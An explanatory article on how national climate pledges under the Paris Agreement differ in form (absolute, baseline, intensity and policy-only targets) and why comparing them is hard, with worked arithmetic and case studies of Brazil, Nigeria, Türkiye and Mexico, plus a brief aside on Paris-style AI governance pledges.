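# Comparing unlike national climate pledges under the Paris Agreement, and what would carry over to AI safety pledges

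## What countries pledge under the Paris Agreement and what it means to compare pledges

The Paris Agreement is a treaty under which almost every state makes promises about its greenhouse gas emissions. Governments adopted it in December 2015, and it entered into force in November 2016. It aims to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C, but it assigns no country an emission target. Each Party (a member state or the European Union) writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. There have been 194 Parties since the withdrawal of the United States took effect in January 2026, according to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026). By 18 November 2026, 167 Parties had submitted a new pledge, according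 to the UNFCCC's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026), a negotiating document from that month's UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey.

Countries have chosen different forms for their pledges. Rhodium Group's *Rhodium Climate Outlook* sorted the 2030 pledges of the G20, a group of large economies. Eleven members had promised a fixed level of emissions or a cut from a past year's level. Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had promised to keep emissions a certain amount below a forecast. China and India had promised both lower emissions per unit of GDP and a share of energy from non-fossil sources. Outside the G20, some countries pledge only laws, programmes or projects, with no emission figure.

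### From negotiated targets to self-written pledges

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of 1992, set the general aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. In 1997 its members added the Kyoto Protocol. IISD's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025) recounts that the Protocol committed industrialised countries, and countries moving to a market economy, to numerical targets for a basket of six gases. Developing countries had no targets. Unlike Paris pledges, the Kyoto targets were negotiated together and all took the same form, a percentage of emissions in a base year (1990 for most countries), so they could be listed in a single column.

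Kyoto's weakness was participation. The United States never ratified it, and Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* says this essentially defeated the Protocol's plan to cap emissions. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues that strict, collectively negotiated targets probably kept some large emitters out. Talks on a successor led to non-binding declarations at Copenhagen in 2009. In Paris in 2015, governments gave up negotiating national targets and let each country set its own.

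The Paris Agreement got nearly every country to join by accepting a looser commitment. Harvard International Review describes ways this can fail. A government may pledge little because it expects no penalty, or pledge something it cannot achieve, and other governments may keep quiet to avoid drawing attention to their own record. These failures are harder to spot when pledges take different forms.

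### What Article 4 requires

The rules on pledges are in Article 4 of the treaty. Much depends on the verbs, since in treaty drafting "shall" creates a legal duty and "should" only a recommendation. These are the main provisions in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*:

| Paragraph | Content | Who | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Prepare, communicate and maintain successive pledges, and pursue domestic measures to achieve them | Every Party | shall |
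| 4.3 | Go beyond the previous pledge and reflect the "highest possible ambition" | Every Party | will |
| 4.4 | Undertake economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets | Developed countries | should |
| 4.4 | Move over time towards economy-wide targets | Developing countries | are encouraged to |
| 4.6 | Submit strategies, plans and actions that reflect their special circumstances | Least developed countries and small island states | may |
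| 4.8 | Provide the information needed for "clarity, transparency and understanding" | Every Party | shall |
| 4.9 | Communicate a pledge every five years | Every Party | shall |
| 4.13 | Account for the pledge | Every Party | shall |

The Paris Agreement's binding duties are nearly all procedural. A Party must have a pledge, renew it, explain it and account for it. It must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the pledge, but if it does so, falling short is not in itself a breach of the treaty. The Agreement does not prescribe a form for the pledge. Article 4.4 comes closest, recommending absolute targets to developed countries and encouraging other countries to move in that direction.

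The rule of progression in Article 4.3 is simple to apply as long as a country keeps its pledges in the same form. A 30% cut goes further than a 20% cut from the same base year. But if a country replaces a cut in emissions per unit of GDP with a cut below a forecast, nobody can tell whether the new pledge goes further until someone converts both into the same terms. The treaty appoints no one to do this or to reject a pledge that is weaker than the last.

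Under Article 4.13, accounting means measuring a Party's emissions against its pledge by agreed rules. These rules are meant to promote qualities such as accuracy, consistency and comparability, and to prevent double counting, where two countries claim the same tonne of reductions. Under Article 13, each Party regularly reports its emissions and progress, and independent experts review the report. The Antalya draft counted 140 first reports and 112 reviews. Under Article 14, the Parties take stock of their collective progress every five years. Article 15 sets up a compliance committee, which must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner.

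Paragraph 4.5 entitles developing countries to support and recognises that more support will allow them to do more. Many of them therefore write a pledge in two parts. The unconditional part is what the country will do with its own means. A target, or part of one, is conditional if the country will meet it only with outside support, such as finance or technology. If a government promises a 10% cut alone and 25% with support, anyone comparing its pledge with others has to decide which figure to use. Rhodium Group counted only unconditional targets, which is defensible but leaves out part of what some countries have offered.

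### Tonnes and inventories

Countries emit several greenhouse gases, which differ in how much they warm the planet per tonne. CO2-equivalent (CO2e) expresses an amount of any gas as the mass of CO2 judged to have the same warming effect over a set period. Reporting under the Paris Agreement uses a period of 100 years and conversion factors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. A tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2e, and a tonne of nitrous oxide as 265. A country that emits 80 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 and half a million tonnes of methane therefore emits 94 Mt CO2e. If the period were 20 years instead, a tonne of methane would count as about 84 tonnes, because methane disappears from the air much faster than CO2. A total in CO2e covers only the gases that a country chose to include. In UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023),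 every pledge covered CO2, 91% covered methane and 89% nitrous oxide, but only 26% covered nitrogen trifluoride, a gas used in making chips.

A national emission inventory is a country's yearly account of what it emits and what its forests and soils absorb. Statisticians calculate most of it by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor. For example, if power stations burn 10 million tonnes of hard coal, and each tonne emits roughly 2.4 tonnes of CO2, the entry is 24 million tonnes of CO2. They do the same for cement, cattle, landfills and other sources, convert everything into CO2e and add it up. The figures for fossil fuels are fairly good because governments already meter and tax fuel, while those for farm soils and forests are much rougher. Article 13 requires every Party to report an inventory using methods the IPCC accepts, even if its pledge contains no emission figure.

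### One outcome in four wordings

Suppose a country emitted 100 Mt CO2e in 2020. Its economy grows by 4% a year, so its GDP in 2035 will be about 1.8 times the 2020 level (1.04^15). Its forecasters expect emissions of 150 Mt in 2035 if the government does nothing new. The government intends to bring that down to 120 Mt, and it can announce this in four ways.

| Form of pledge | Wording | Arithmetic | What a reader needs to recover 120 Mt |
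|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute target | Limit emissions in 2035 to 20% above 2020 | 120 ÷ 100 = 1.20 | Emissions in 2020 |
| Baseline target | Emit 20% less than the forecast for 2035 | 120 ÷ 150 = 0.80 | The forecast |
| Intensity target | Emit about 33% less per unit of GDP than in 2020 | (120 ÷ 100) ÷ 1.80 = 0.67 | Emissions in 2020 and GDP growth to 2035 |
| Policy-only pledge | Close the oldest coal plants and adopt a building code | None | A model of what the policies will do |

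Emissions would be 120 Mt under every wording. The absolute wording sounds like permission to pollute more, while the baseline and intensity wordings sound like cuts. A newspaper that ranked countries by headline percentage would put the intensity version first.

The pledges all allow 120 Mt when the government announces them, but they may allow different amounts later if its forecasts prove wrong or change. If the economy grows by only 3% a year, the intensity pledge would allow about 104 Mt, while the absolute pledge would still allow 120 Mt. If the government later raises its emissions forecast to 170 Mt and keeps the 20% cut, the baseline pledge would allow 136 Mt.

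### Three meanings of "comparable"

People who want pledges to be comparable may be asking for quite different things.

People comparing pledges may want to know what each country promised. For the invented country, they would need to work out the 120 Mt from the published wording, which is impossible if the government doesn't publish its forecast or its growth assumption. In a real case, Saudi Arabia pledged to emit 278 Mt less in 2030 than one of two possible forecasts, but Rhodium Group found that it gave no information about either. In 2018, at a conference in Katowice, Poland, the Parties agreed on a list of information that should prevent such gaps. The list is part of UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018).

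People comparing pledges may want to know whether each country delivered, which requires measuring the result in the same terms as the pledge. The 2035 emissions inventory is enough to check an absolute target. An intensity target also requires GDP, and a baseline target also requires the forecast and a public record of any changes to it. An analyst can check each country separately, and can establish that one met its intensity target and another missed its absolute target without a common scale for the two.

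People may instead want to know which country is trying harder, which is difficult to judge for different reasons. Suppose the invented country's emissions would have reached only 125 Mt without new policies, not the forecast 150 Mt. Then the government's advertised reduction of 30 Mt would require a cut of only 5 Mt. Even with an honest forecast, people would disagree about how much to expect from a poor country, or from one that has burned coal for two centuries.

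Whether a country meets its pledge is a poor guide to how much effort it makes. Rhodium Group's projections for the G20, made before the 2035 pledges came in, illustrate this. Under the policies of the time, G20 emissions were likely to be 9–15% below 2019 levels by 2030. If every member had met its pledge exactly, the fall would have been 7–14%. Mexico and Turkey were very likely to beat their targets because they had set them against forecasts that overestimated growth in emissions. Canada and the United Kingdom were off track to meet theirs, although their emissions were falling. No authority under the treaty decides whether a pledge is ambitious enough. Under the Katowice list, each Party is asked to explain why it considers its own pledge fair and ambitious, but not to compare it with other pledges.

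Governments still disagree about how much comparison they have accepted. *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026), published by the advocacy organisation Third World Network, describes the argument at Antalya. The European Union, the United Kingdom and other developed countries, joined by small island states and the least developed countries, wanted guidance that would make future pledges quantifiable and comparable. China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, answered that pledges are not meant to be added up and that comparing them would be "intrusive". Egypt objected that a pledge could have the most complicated features and "still have no ambition". Egypt is right that even a detailed description cannot show how much effort a pledge involves. But objections to ranking do not justify withholding the forecast behind a target,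 since a government can publish it and still refuse to be ranked. The negotiators had no agreed text by 19 November and handed the matter to the conference's presidency. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the conference ended without its main political text, which the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected in the final hours.

Some authors now want to use the Paris model for artificial intelligence. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes a framework of voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals. Palacio (2026), in *What AI Governance Demands*, calls for an "AI Paris Agreement" in which commitments evolve over time and are backed by independent testing. If states wrote their own pledges to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, these would differ in form at least as much as climate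 pledges do. One government might limit the computing power used to train a model, while another might require companies to report accidents or pay for a testing institute. Nobody can convert such pledges into tonnes of emissions, so it is unclear how much of the process used for climate pledges would still work.

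## Absolute emission targets and the movement towards them

An absolute target sets how much a country may emit, regardless of how its economy performs or what its forecasters expected. But two governments that promise "30% below 2005" can still be committing to quite different things.

### Percentages, tonnages and budgets

Most absolute targets are a percentage cut from emissions in a past year, called the base year. UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2024) covered the latest pledges of all 195 countries and blocs that were then Parties. It found that 37% of Parties had such targets, with cuts ranging from 7.2% to 88.0%. A further 4% named a year or period in which their emissions would peak.

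Some governments state their targets directly in tonnes. Argentina's 2021 pledge capped its 2030 emissions at 349 Mt CO2e, and South Africa's pledge of the same year gave a range of 350–420 Mt. A percentage and a tonnage are interchangeable as long as everyone agrees on the base-year figure. For example, a target of 30% below 500 Mt is 350 Mt. If statisticians later revise the base-year figure, the same percentage gives a different tonnage.

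Both versions usually apply to a single year and leave the path to it open. Suppose a country emits 100 Mt in 2020 and promises 70 Mt in 2030. If it cuts 3 Mt every year, it emits 835 Mt from 2021 to 2030. If it stays at 100 Mt through 2029 and then closes enough coal plants to reach 70 Mt in 2030, it still meets the target but emits 970 Mt, or 16% more. Warming depends largely on cumulative CO2, so the later cut would lead to more warming.

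A multi-year budget caps total emissions over a period, which a single-year target does not. Chile's 2020 pledge includes both, limiting emissions to 1,100 Mt CO2e over 2020–2030 and to 95 Mt in 2030. The 2030 limit is useful because a country with only a budget could cut early and finish the period with emissions rising. Few governments have done the same as Chile. In the UNFCCC's 2024 count, 2% of Parties had a carbon budget alongside an absolute target, while 87% had a single-year target for 2030.

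### Choosing the base year, the gases and the sectors

A government that picks its own base year can make the same target look larger or smaller. Suppose a country emitted 100 Mt in 1990, 130 Mt in 2005 and 110 Mt in 2020, and now promises to emit 78 Mt in 2035. It can announce a cut of 22% from 1990, 40% from 2005 or 29% from 2020. In the 2024 count, 23% of Parties measured from 1990 and 62% from a year between 2000 and 2020. The European Union and its members, which have one joint pledge but count as 28 Parties, made up more than half of the 1990 group.

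A country's choice of base year often reflects its history. Russia measures from 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed. Its promise to keep 2030 emissions to 70% of the 1990 level allowed growth, because emissions were already well below that level when it made the pledge. Japan measures from fiscal year 2013, when most of its nuclear reactors stood idle after the Fukushima accident and its power companies were burning more gas and coal. The published percentages can't be ranked until they are converted to a common year, but both countries disclose their base years, so anyone with the emissions inventories can do the conversion.

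Coverage is harder to correct for. If a country emits 80 Mt of CO2 and 20 Mt CO2e of methane, a 40% cut in CO2 alone reduces the total by 32%, and by less if methane grows in the meantime. Pledges can also leave out sectors. The UNFCCC classed 81% of Parties as having economy-wide targets in 2024, but its definition allows such a target to cover "almost all" sectors, and only 66% of Parties covered every one. All the pledges included energy, while 76% of Parties included industrial processes, such as the chemical reaction that releases CO2 when cement is made. Governments that left something out usually explained that the source was negligible, or that they lacked reliable data or the staff to produce it.

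### Forests in one year, both or neither

Forests and soils are a "sink" when they absorb more CO2 than they release, and inventories record the difference as a negative number. "Gross" emissions leave out land use, while "net" emissions include it. A government has to choose one of these measures for the base year and one for the target year, and the two don't have to match.

Suppose a country's factories, vehicles, farms and other sources emitted 100 Mt in the base year, and its forests absorbed 20 Mt. It promises a 30% cut, and its forests keep absorbing 20 Mt a year.

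| Forests counted in | Base-year figure | Target (30% lower) | What other sources may emit | Real cut in other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither year | 100 Mt | 70 Mt | 70 Mt | 30% |
| Both years | 80 Mt | 56 Mt | 76 Mt | 24% |
| Target year only | 100 Mt | 70 Mt | 90 Mt | 10% |
| Base year only | 80 Mt | 56 Mt | 56 Mt | 44% |

The same "30%" target can therefore require a cut of anywhere from 10% to 44%. No government has much reason to choose the last row. The third row is tempting because it gives the country credit for trees that were absorbing carbon anyway.

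New Zealand openly compares net emissions in the target year with gross emissions in the base year. Its 2030 target sets net emissions 50% below gross emissions in 2005. A reasonable defence is that New Zealand's plantation forests are planted and harvested in waves, so net emissions in any single year depend partly on how much people planted decades earlier. The practice also dates back to the Kyoto Protocol, under which most industrialised countries left forests out of their 1990 base but could count some forest absorption later. Still, New Zealand's 50% is a different quantity from a 50% cut measured against a net base year.

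Counting forests in both the base year and the target year can also make a target look more demanding than it is, if landowners were clearing a lot of forest in the base year. If clearing emitted 50 Mt that year and other sources emitted 100 Mt, the base is 150 Mt, and a 30% cut allows 105 Mt. If clearing then stops completely, total emissions from the other sources can grow by 5% and the country still meets its target. This partly applies to Australia, where clearing was high in the 2005 base year and most of the fall in net emissions since then has come from land use. Keeping a tonne of CO2 stored in trees is as good for the atmosphere as avoiding a tonne from fossil fuels. But a country can stop clearing forest only once, and a fire can release the stored carbon.

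Governments and climate scientists disagree on which forests count. National inventories generally credit a country with all the carbon absorbed on land it manages. Part of that absorption is a natural response to the extra CO2 in the air, and scientists' models tend not to count it as human activity. The UNFCCC put global emissions in 2019 at 52.9 billion tonnes (Gt) CO2e without land use and about 56.7 Gt with it, using the scientists' definition. It noted that adding up national inventories would give a lower total.

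### When the base year changes

Emission inventories for past years are estimates, and statisticians revise them when they get better satellite images or emission factors. A revision to the base year changes how many tonnes a percentage target allows. If the target is a 40% cut, every 10 Mt added to the base year lets the country emit 6 Mt more in the target year, even though the wording of the pledge stays the same.

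Brazil is the best-known case. All its pledges use 2005 as the base year, when high deforestation in the Amazon produced a large part of the country's emissions. Deforestation emissions are among the hardest to estimate, and the official figure for 2005 has changed a great deal.

| Brazil's pledge | Emissions in 2005, as then estimated | Cut by 2030 | Emissions allowed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
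| 2015 | 2.1 Gt | 43% (indicative) | 1.2 Gt |
| 2020 | 2.8 Gt | 43% | 1.6 Gt |
| 2022 | 2.56 Gt | 50% | 1.28 Gt |
| 2023 | 2.56 Gt | 53% | 1.2 Gt |

In 2020 Brazil repeated its 43% target but adopted a newer inventory, which raised the emissions this target allowed by about 0.4 Gt, roughly the United Kingdom's annual emissions. The new pledge fell short of the rule of progression because it kept the same headline percentage while allowing more tonnes. The 2023 pledge restored the 2015 tonnage, which required raising the headline percentage by ten points. Brazil's pledge for 2035 gives both a percentage (59–67% below 2005) and a tonnage (0.85–1.05 Gt), which makes any later change easy to see.

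An upward revision to the emissions inventory weakens a percentage target when it adds more to the base year than to recent years, as can easily happen when the base year was a peak for deforestation. But if statisticians find that they have been undercounting methane from cattle by a tenth in every year, measured emissions rise in both the base year and the target year, and farmers have as much to do as before. With a fixed tonnage, if the missing methane is added to the inventory after the government has promised 349 Mt, the target becomes harder to meet although nothing in the country has changed. The sensible remedy is to publish the percentage, the tonnage and the inventory together, so that outsiders can redo the calculation.

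In the 2023 count by UNFCCC, 84% of the Parties that had submitted new or updated pledges had changed the basis of their targets, either the reference point or the forecast. UNFCCC regarded these changes as an improvement in quality, but acknowledged that they significantly altered the expected emissions of some Parties. Much of the change probably is improvement. NDC Partnership's *How Countries Strengthened Their NDCs in the 2025 Cycle*, a review of 54 of its members' recent pledges, found that nearly all were based on better emissions accounting or modelling. Better accounting also changes base-year figures, so the countries doing the most honest work on their inventories may look as if they are changing the terms of their pledges to suit themselves.

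Nigeria's latest pledge changes both the base and the type of target. In 2021, Nigeria promised to emit 20% less than a 2030 forecast of 453 Mt with its own means (362 Mt), and 47% less with foreign support (240 Mt). In 2025, it dropped the forecast and promised cuts from the 2018 level, of 29% by 2030 and 32% by 2035. If 2018 emissions were 347 Mt, as stated in the 2021 pledge, a 29% cut would leave 246 Mt in 2030, close to what Nigeria had earlier offered only on condition of support. But if the inventory for 2018 came out at 510 Mt, the same cut would leave 362 Mt, which equals the old unconditional target. (A higher 2018 figure would probably have raised the old forecast too, so even this comparison isn't quite fair.) An analyst therefore needs the inventory behind each pledge to judge whether the new one goes further.

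### Are countries converging?

"Economy-wide" and "absolute" mean different things, though people often confuse them. An economy-wide target covers all or nearly all emitting sectors, but it can take any form, including a cut from a forecast or a cut per unit of GDP. An absolute target can cover a single sector, such as an island state's promise to halve its power stations' emissions from 2015 levels. In 2023 the Parties encouraged each other to put forward economy-wide targets covering all gases, sectors and categories in their next pledges, but did not ask for absolute targets.

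The UN's yearly synthesis reports follow economy-wide coverage more closely than they follow absolute targets, and each describes its own set of Parties.

| Synthesis report | Pledges covered | Parties | Share of global emissions | Parties with economy-wide targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Latest pledge of every Party | 195 | 95% | 80% |
| 2024 | Latest pledge of every Party | 195 | 95% | 81% |
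| 2025 | New pledges from January 2024 to September 2025 | 64 | About 30% | 89% |

In UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), 89% of 64 Parties' new pledges were economy-wide, up from 81% of the same Parties' previous pledges. (The 2024 figure for all 195 Parties was also 81%, but that is a coincidence.) Comparing the same Parties is fair, but the rise is only from about 52 countries to 57, and UNFCCC warned against drawing global conclusions from so small a group. Down To Earth's *Global emissions curve is bending downward* (2025) nevertheless reported that 89% of "countries" now had economy-wide targets, which would be more than 170 countries.

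Later counts covered more pledges. UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers NDC synthesis report update*, from November 2025, added 49 Parties and brought coverage to 69% of emissions. The October 2026 synthesis covered 127 pledges from 154 Parties, according to Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* put the synthesis's coverage at 71% of emissions and noted that the United States was no longer included. Because the United States had an absolute target, its departure alone lowers the number of Parties with one, even though no government changed its mind about which form is best.

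A separate count suggests that the 89% was on the high side. The UN Development Programme's *What third-generation NDCs mean for global climate action* found economy-wide targets for 2035 in 75% of new pledges. The two figures don't contradict each other, because this analysis included more countries and counted only pledges with a 2035 target. The and share therefore depends on which countries are included and which targets qualify.

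For absolute targets the statistics are thinner. UNFCCC's 2023 report described "an increasing number of Parties" moving to them, and the 2024 report repeated the phrase, neither time with an earlier share for comparison. The 2024 breakdown by type is the most useful snapshot:

| Type of target or contribution, 2024 | Share of Parties |
|---|---|
| Cut from a base year's emissions | 37% |
| Cut from a forecast, or per unit of GDP | 46% |
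| Strategies, plans and actions | 51% |
| Side benefits of adaptation or economic diversification | 46% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because a pledge can contain several types. The second row also merges two forms that behave differently. The European Union accounts for much of the 37%, which corresponds to about 72 Parties. Of these, 28 are the EU and its members, which share one pledge. Counting pledges instead of Parties, about 45 out of 168, or 27%, had a base-year target. Absolute targets were still a minority choice in 2024.

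The clearest movement since then has come from individual large emitters. Chile had already replaced its target per unit of GDP with its cap and budget in 2020. In the latest round, Indonesia and Mexico, like Nigeria, stopped measuring their targets against a forecast. Indonesia now uses its 2019 emissions as the reference, and Mexico states its 2035 target in tonnes. China, until then the largest country without an absolute target, promised a cut from its peak level. China produces more than a quarter of the world's emissions, so its switch puts more tonnes under absolute targets than dozens of smaller countries could.

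No rule required these changes, and one does not look close. The Antalya conference ended without consensus on guidance about the features of pledges (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*), and the item passes automatically to the next session. Turkey, the host, is among the countries that did not switch. Its 2035 pledge is a 466 Mt reduction from a forecast, which would leave its emissions at about 643 Mt.

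## Targets set against a business-as-usual forecast

A baseline target is a pledge to emit a stated percentage less than a forecast for the target year. The forecast, or business-as-usual (BAU) baseline, is an estimate of what the country would emit without the pledged action. The calculation is short:

permitted emissions = forecast × (1 − pledged cut)

If the invented country's government raises its 2035 forecast from 150 to 165 Mt and keeps the 20% cut, permitted emissions rise from 120 to 132 Mt. Some governments instead promise to emit a fixed number of tonnes below the forecast. The same revision then has a larger effect, because the limit rises by the full 15 Mt. A promise to emit 30 Mt less than the forecast would permit 120 Mt before the revision and 135 Mt after it.

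### What goes into a forecast

Forecasters often start from a simple identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × GDP per person × emissions per unit of GDP

Demographers forecast the first term and economists forecast the second. The third depends mostly on the energy mix, so forecasting it means guessing which power stations companies will build, how many people will buy cars and what those cars will run on.

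With the invented country's GDP growing by 4% a year, a forecast of 150 Mt implies that emissions per unit of GDP fall by about 17% from 2020 to 2035. Assuming either GDP growth of 4.7% a year or a fall of only 8% in emissions per unit of GDP would be enough to add 15 Mt to the forecast, and few readers would object to either assumption.

The forecaster must also decide which existing policies belong to business as usual. Suppose parliament has already passed an efficiency law that will save 15 Mt by 2035. The forecast is 150 Mt if it includes the law and 165 Mt if it doesn't. With the higher forecast, the government can count the law's savings towards its new pledge.

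A government has reason to answer each of these questions in the way that raises the forecast. With a forecast of 165 Mt, it can keep its 20% target and emit 12 Mt more, or keep the 120 Mt limit and announce a 27% cut. Critics would also struggle to prove the forecast wrong, because the future without the new policies never happens. If emissions in 2035 are 118 Mt, the government can credit its policies while critics say the forecast was inflated, and the emissions inventory is consistent with both explanations.

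### Türkiye's pledge for 2035

Türkiye's *The Second Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC 3.0)* (2025) sets an emissions limit of 643 Mt for 2035, 42% below its forecast of 1,109 Mt. The country emitted 517 Mt in 2024.

Türkiye's forecast and limit both include absorption by forests, which is nearly 70 Mt a year, so they should be compared with emissions figures that also include it. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) gives emissions with and without forests. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates national pledges, excludes forests from its analysis, and its *2035 NDC* (2026) estimates the equivalent limit without them.

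| Türkiye, Mt CO2e | With forests | Without forests |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2023 | 486 | 555 |
| Emissions in 2024 | 517 | 585 |
| Pledged limit for 2035 | 643 | 694 (estimate) |
| Government's forecast for 2035 | 1,109 | Not published |
| Limit compared with 2024 | 24% higher | 19% higher |

Whether or not forests are counted, the "cut" is an increase in emissions. CGS (2026), a research centre at the University of Maryland, put the increase at 31% by measuring from 2023, when emissions were lower. Figures with and without forests are easy to mix up. Climate Action Tracker's *Türkiye* describes the forecast as nearly double the country's 2024 emissions, but it compares a forecast that includes forests with emissions that exclude them. With forests included in both figures, the forecast is 2.1 times the 2024 level.

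Türkiye can probably meet its pledge without adopting any new policy. Its net emissions grew by about 2% a year from 2018 to 2024, and would have to grow by about 7% a year from then on to reach the forecast 1,109 Mt in 2035. If they continue to grow at 2%, they will reach about 645 Mt, almost exactly the pledged limit. Even this may overstate the trend, because emissions jumped in 2024. At the slower growth rate of 2018 to 2023, they would reach only about 558 Mt. Climate Action Tracker projected that emissions excluding forests would be 551–641 Mt in 2035 under existing policies, below the 694 Mt it estimated as the pledged limit on the same basis.

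The government could reply that its forecast starts from 2018 and leaves out everything it has done since. On a steady path from the 2018 level to 1,109 Mt, emissions would have reached about 627 Mt in 2024, about 109 Mt above the actual level. For that reply to hold, policies adopted since 2018 would have to explain most of the gap, but Türkiye has no estimate of what its policies achieve. In UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), a record of questions between governments, Japan asked why Türkiye had entered the effects of its policies as "not estimated". Türkiye answered that the policies overlap, so it could not separate their effects without risking double counting. That is a real difficulty, but without an estimate the forecast remains unsupported.

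The pledge names the modelling framework and the 2018 inventory behind the forecast, but leaves the main assumptions, data sources and sector figures to the country's next transparency report, due by the end of 2026. Outsiders therefore had to judge the target for a year without being able to reproduce the forecast it depends on.

Türkiye's older target for 2030 has a different problem, an outdated forecast. In 2015, the government used 2012 data to forecast that emissions would reach 1,175 Mt in 2030 under business as usual. It first promised to emit 21% less than this, and in 2023 it raised the cut to 41% without changing the forecast. Emissions had grown far more slowly than the forecast assumed, so the government could nearly double the promised percentage cut and still set a limit of 695 Mt, well above the level emissions were heading towards.

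The new forecast for 2035 is lower than the old one for 2030, so the government has in effect admitted that the old one was too high, but it has not changed the 2030 target. It has not published yearly figures for the new forecast, but if emissions grew steadily from 2018 to the new 2035 forecast, they would reach about 855 Mt in 2030. A 41% cut from that would allow about 505 Mt, less than Türkiye emitted in 2024.

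### Mexico's revised forecast

Mexico's revision was far smaller than these gaps, and it ended up in court. Its first pledge, from 2015, was to use its own resources to emit 22% less in 2030 than forecast, or 36% less with foreign support. In December 2020, the environment ministry's update, SEMARNAT's *Contribución Determinada a nivel Nacional* (2020), kept both percentages. But the forecast rose from 973 Mt to 991 Mt, according to slides by PAN, an opposition party. That increase raises the emissions allowed under a 22% cut from 759 Mt to 773 Mt.

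The update also gave less detail than the first pledge, which showed how much each sector would contribute to the unconditional cut. The update broke down only the forecast, according to Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker*. This made the revision's effect hard to establish. Climate Action Tracker concluded that the update allowed more emissions outside forestry, assuming that forests would absorb as many tonnes as in the first pledge. If forests instead contributed the same percentage as before, the limit on other sources would not have changed.

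Greenpeace México went to court in March 2021 to prevent an extra 14 Mt of emissions, according to Energía Debate's *Compromisos climáticos de México deben ser más ambiciosos y progresivos*. That figure matches the difference between the two limits. Greenpeace won an injunction that year, and the 2015 commitments applied again. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Instituto Nacional de Ecología y Cambio Climático and Others*, the injunction was to last only until a higher court ruled. In December 2022 that court found that Greenpeace had not proved either that the 2020 update was regressive or that it would allow up to 14 Mt more, and dismissed the case. Climate Action Tracker's *Mexico* still describes the update as revoked, and the case has become a standard example of a court striking down a weakened pledge.

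By then Mexico had replaced the disputed pledge. In November 2022 it promised to emit up to 35% less than the forecast, with 30% coming from its own resources and 5% from international support already agreed. With further support, the cut would reach 40%. The forecast stayed close to its 2020 level. If it was still about 991 Mt, a 30% cut would allow emissions of roughly 694 Mt, less than the 759 Mt allowed under the first pledge.

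Climate Action Tracker nevertheless found the 2022 pledge weaker than the first, because the new forecast included more absorption by forests. The 2030 figure rose from 14 Mt in the first pledge to 158 Mt, which allows other sources to emit more.

| Mexico's pledge for 2030 | Cut with own means | Permitted emissions without forests, as Climate Action Tracker now estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22% | 757 Mt |
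| 2020 | 22% | 882–954 Mt |
| 2022 | 30% | 803–874 Mt |

These estimates also change over time. Climate Action Tracker put the 2020 limit at 774 Mt when Mexico submitted the update and has since raised it by more than 100 Mt. It attributes the increase to new conversion factors for the gases. The court had reason to be cautious about a claim of 14 Mt when specialists' estimates for the same pledge differ by many times that amount.

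For 2035, Mexico dropped the forecast and set a limit on net emissions of 364–404 Mt using its own resources, or 332–363 Mt with outside support. In an assessment of Mexico's climate policy, CGS (2026) welcomed the change and described the old forecast as highly uncertain.

### Checking national forecasts against one model

An outside forecast made the same way for every country can show whether a government's own forecast looks high. *A unified modelling framework for projecting sectoral greenhouse gas emissions* (Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2024) provides one for 173 countries and five sectors: energy, industry, transport, buildings and agriculture. Together these account for 99% of the world's emissions outside land use.

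They apply the Kaya identity to each sector. For population and GDP, they use a published "middle of the road" scenario, in which social and economic trends continue much as before, and adjust its early years with International Monetary Fund forecasts. They project each sector's emissions per unit of GDP with a statistical model that relates each year's value to earlier years and to income, age structure, education and urbanisation, using emissions data up to 2018. Because a single country's record is short, the estimates start from the pattern common to all countries and depart from it as far as that country's data justify. They then multiply the terms to get emissions, repeating the calculation thousands of times to produce a middle estimate and a range for each country.

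Indonesia, Iran and Türkiye each forecast 2030 emissions more than 50% above the model's middle estimate. All three might beat their unconditional targets without substantial changes in policy or technology. For Mexico, most of the difference came from the energy sector, where emissions grew much faster in the government's forecast than in the model's.

Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma projected emissions for 173 countries, but they compared national forecasts with their own for only three, plus Mexico in a supplement. They call the comparison a brief exploratory analysis and leave a fuller one to later research. Four selected countries cannot show how common inflated forecasts are, yet the study is often credited with a broader finding. The news site FinChannel, for example, reported that the pledges of "many countries" require essentially no departure from business as usual.

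The model also leaves out land use, which all of Türkiye's figures include. The researchers rescaled each national forecast to match their own data in its base year, which corrects for the starting level but not for different expectations about forests. Leaving out land use could explain only a small part of a 50% gap for Türkiye, but it matters more for Indonesia, where cleared forests and burning peat have produced a large share of emissions.

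Business as usual also has a different meaning in the two kinds of forecast. The model extends past trends, including any effects of earlier climate policies. A government that leaves out those policies will get a higher emissions forecast, even if it is forecasting honestly. The model's ranges are also too narrow, as the researchers acknowledge, because they assume a single path for GDP and population. A finance ministry that sincerely expected faster growth could produce a forecast outside the range.

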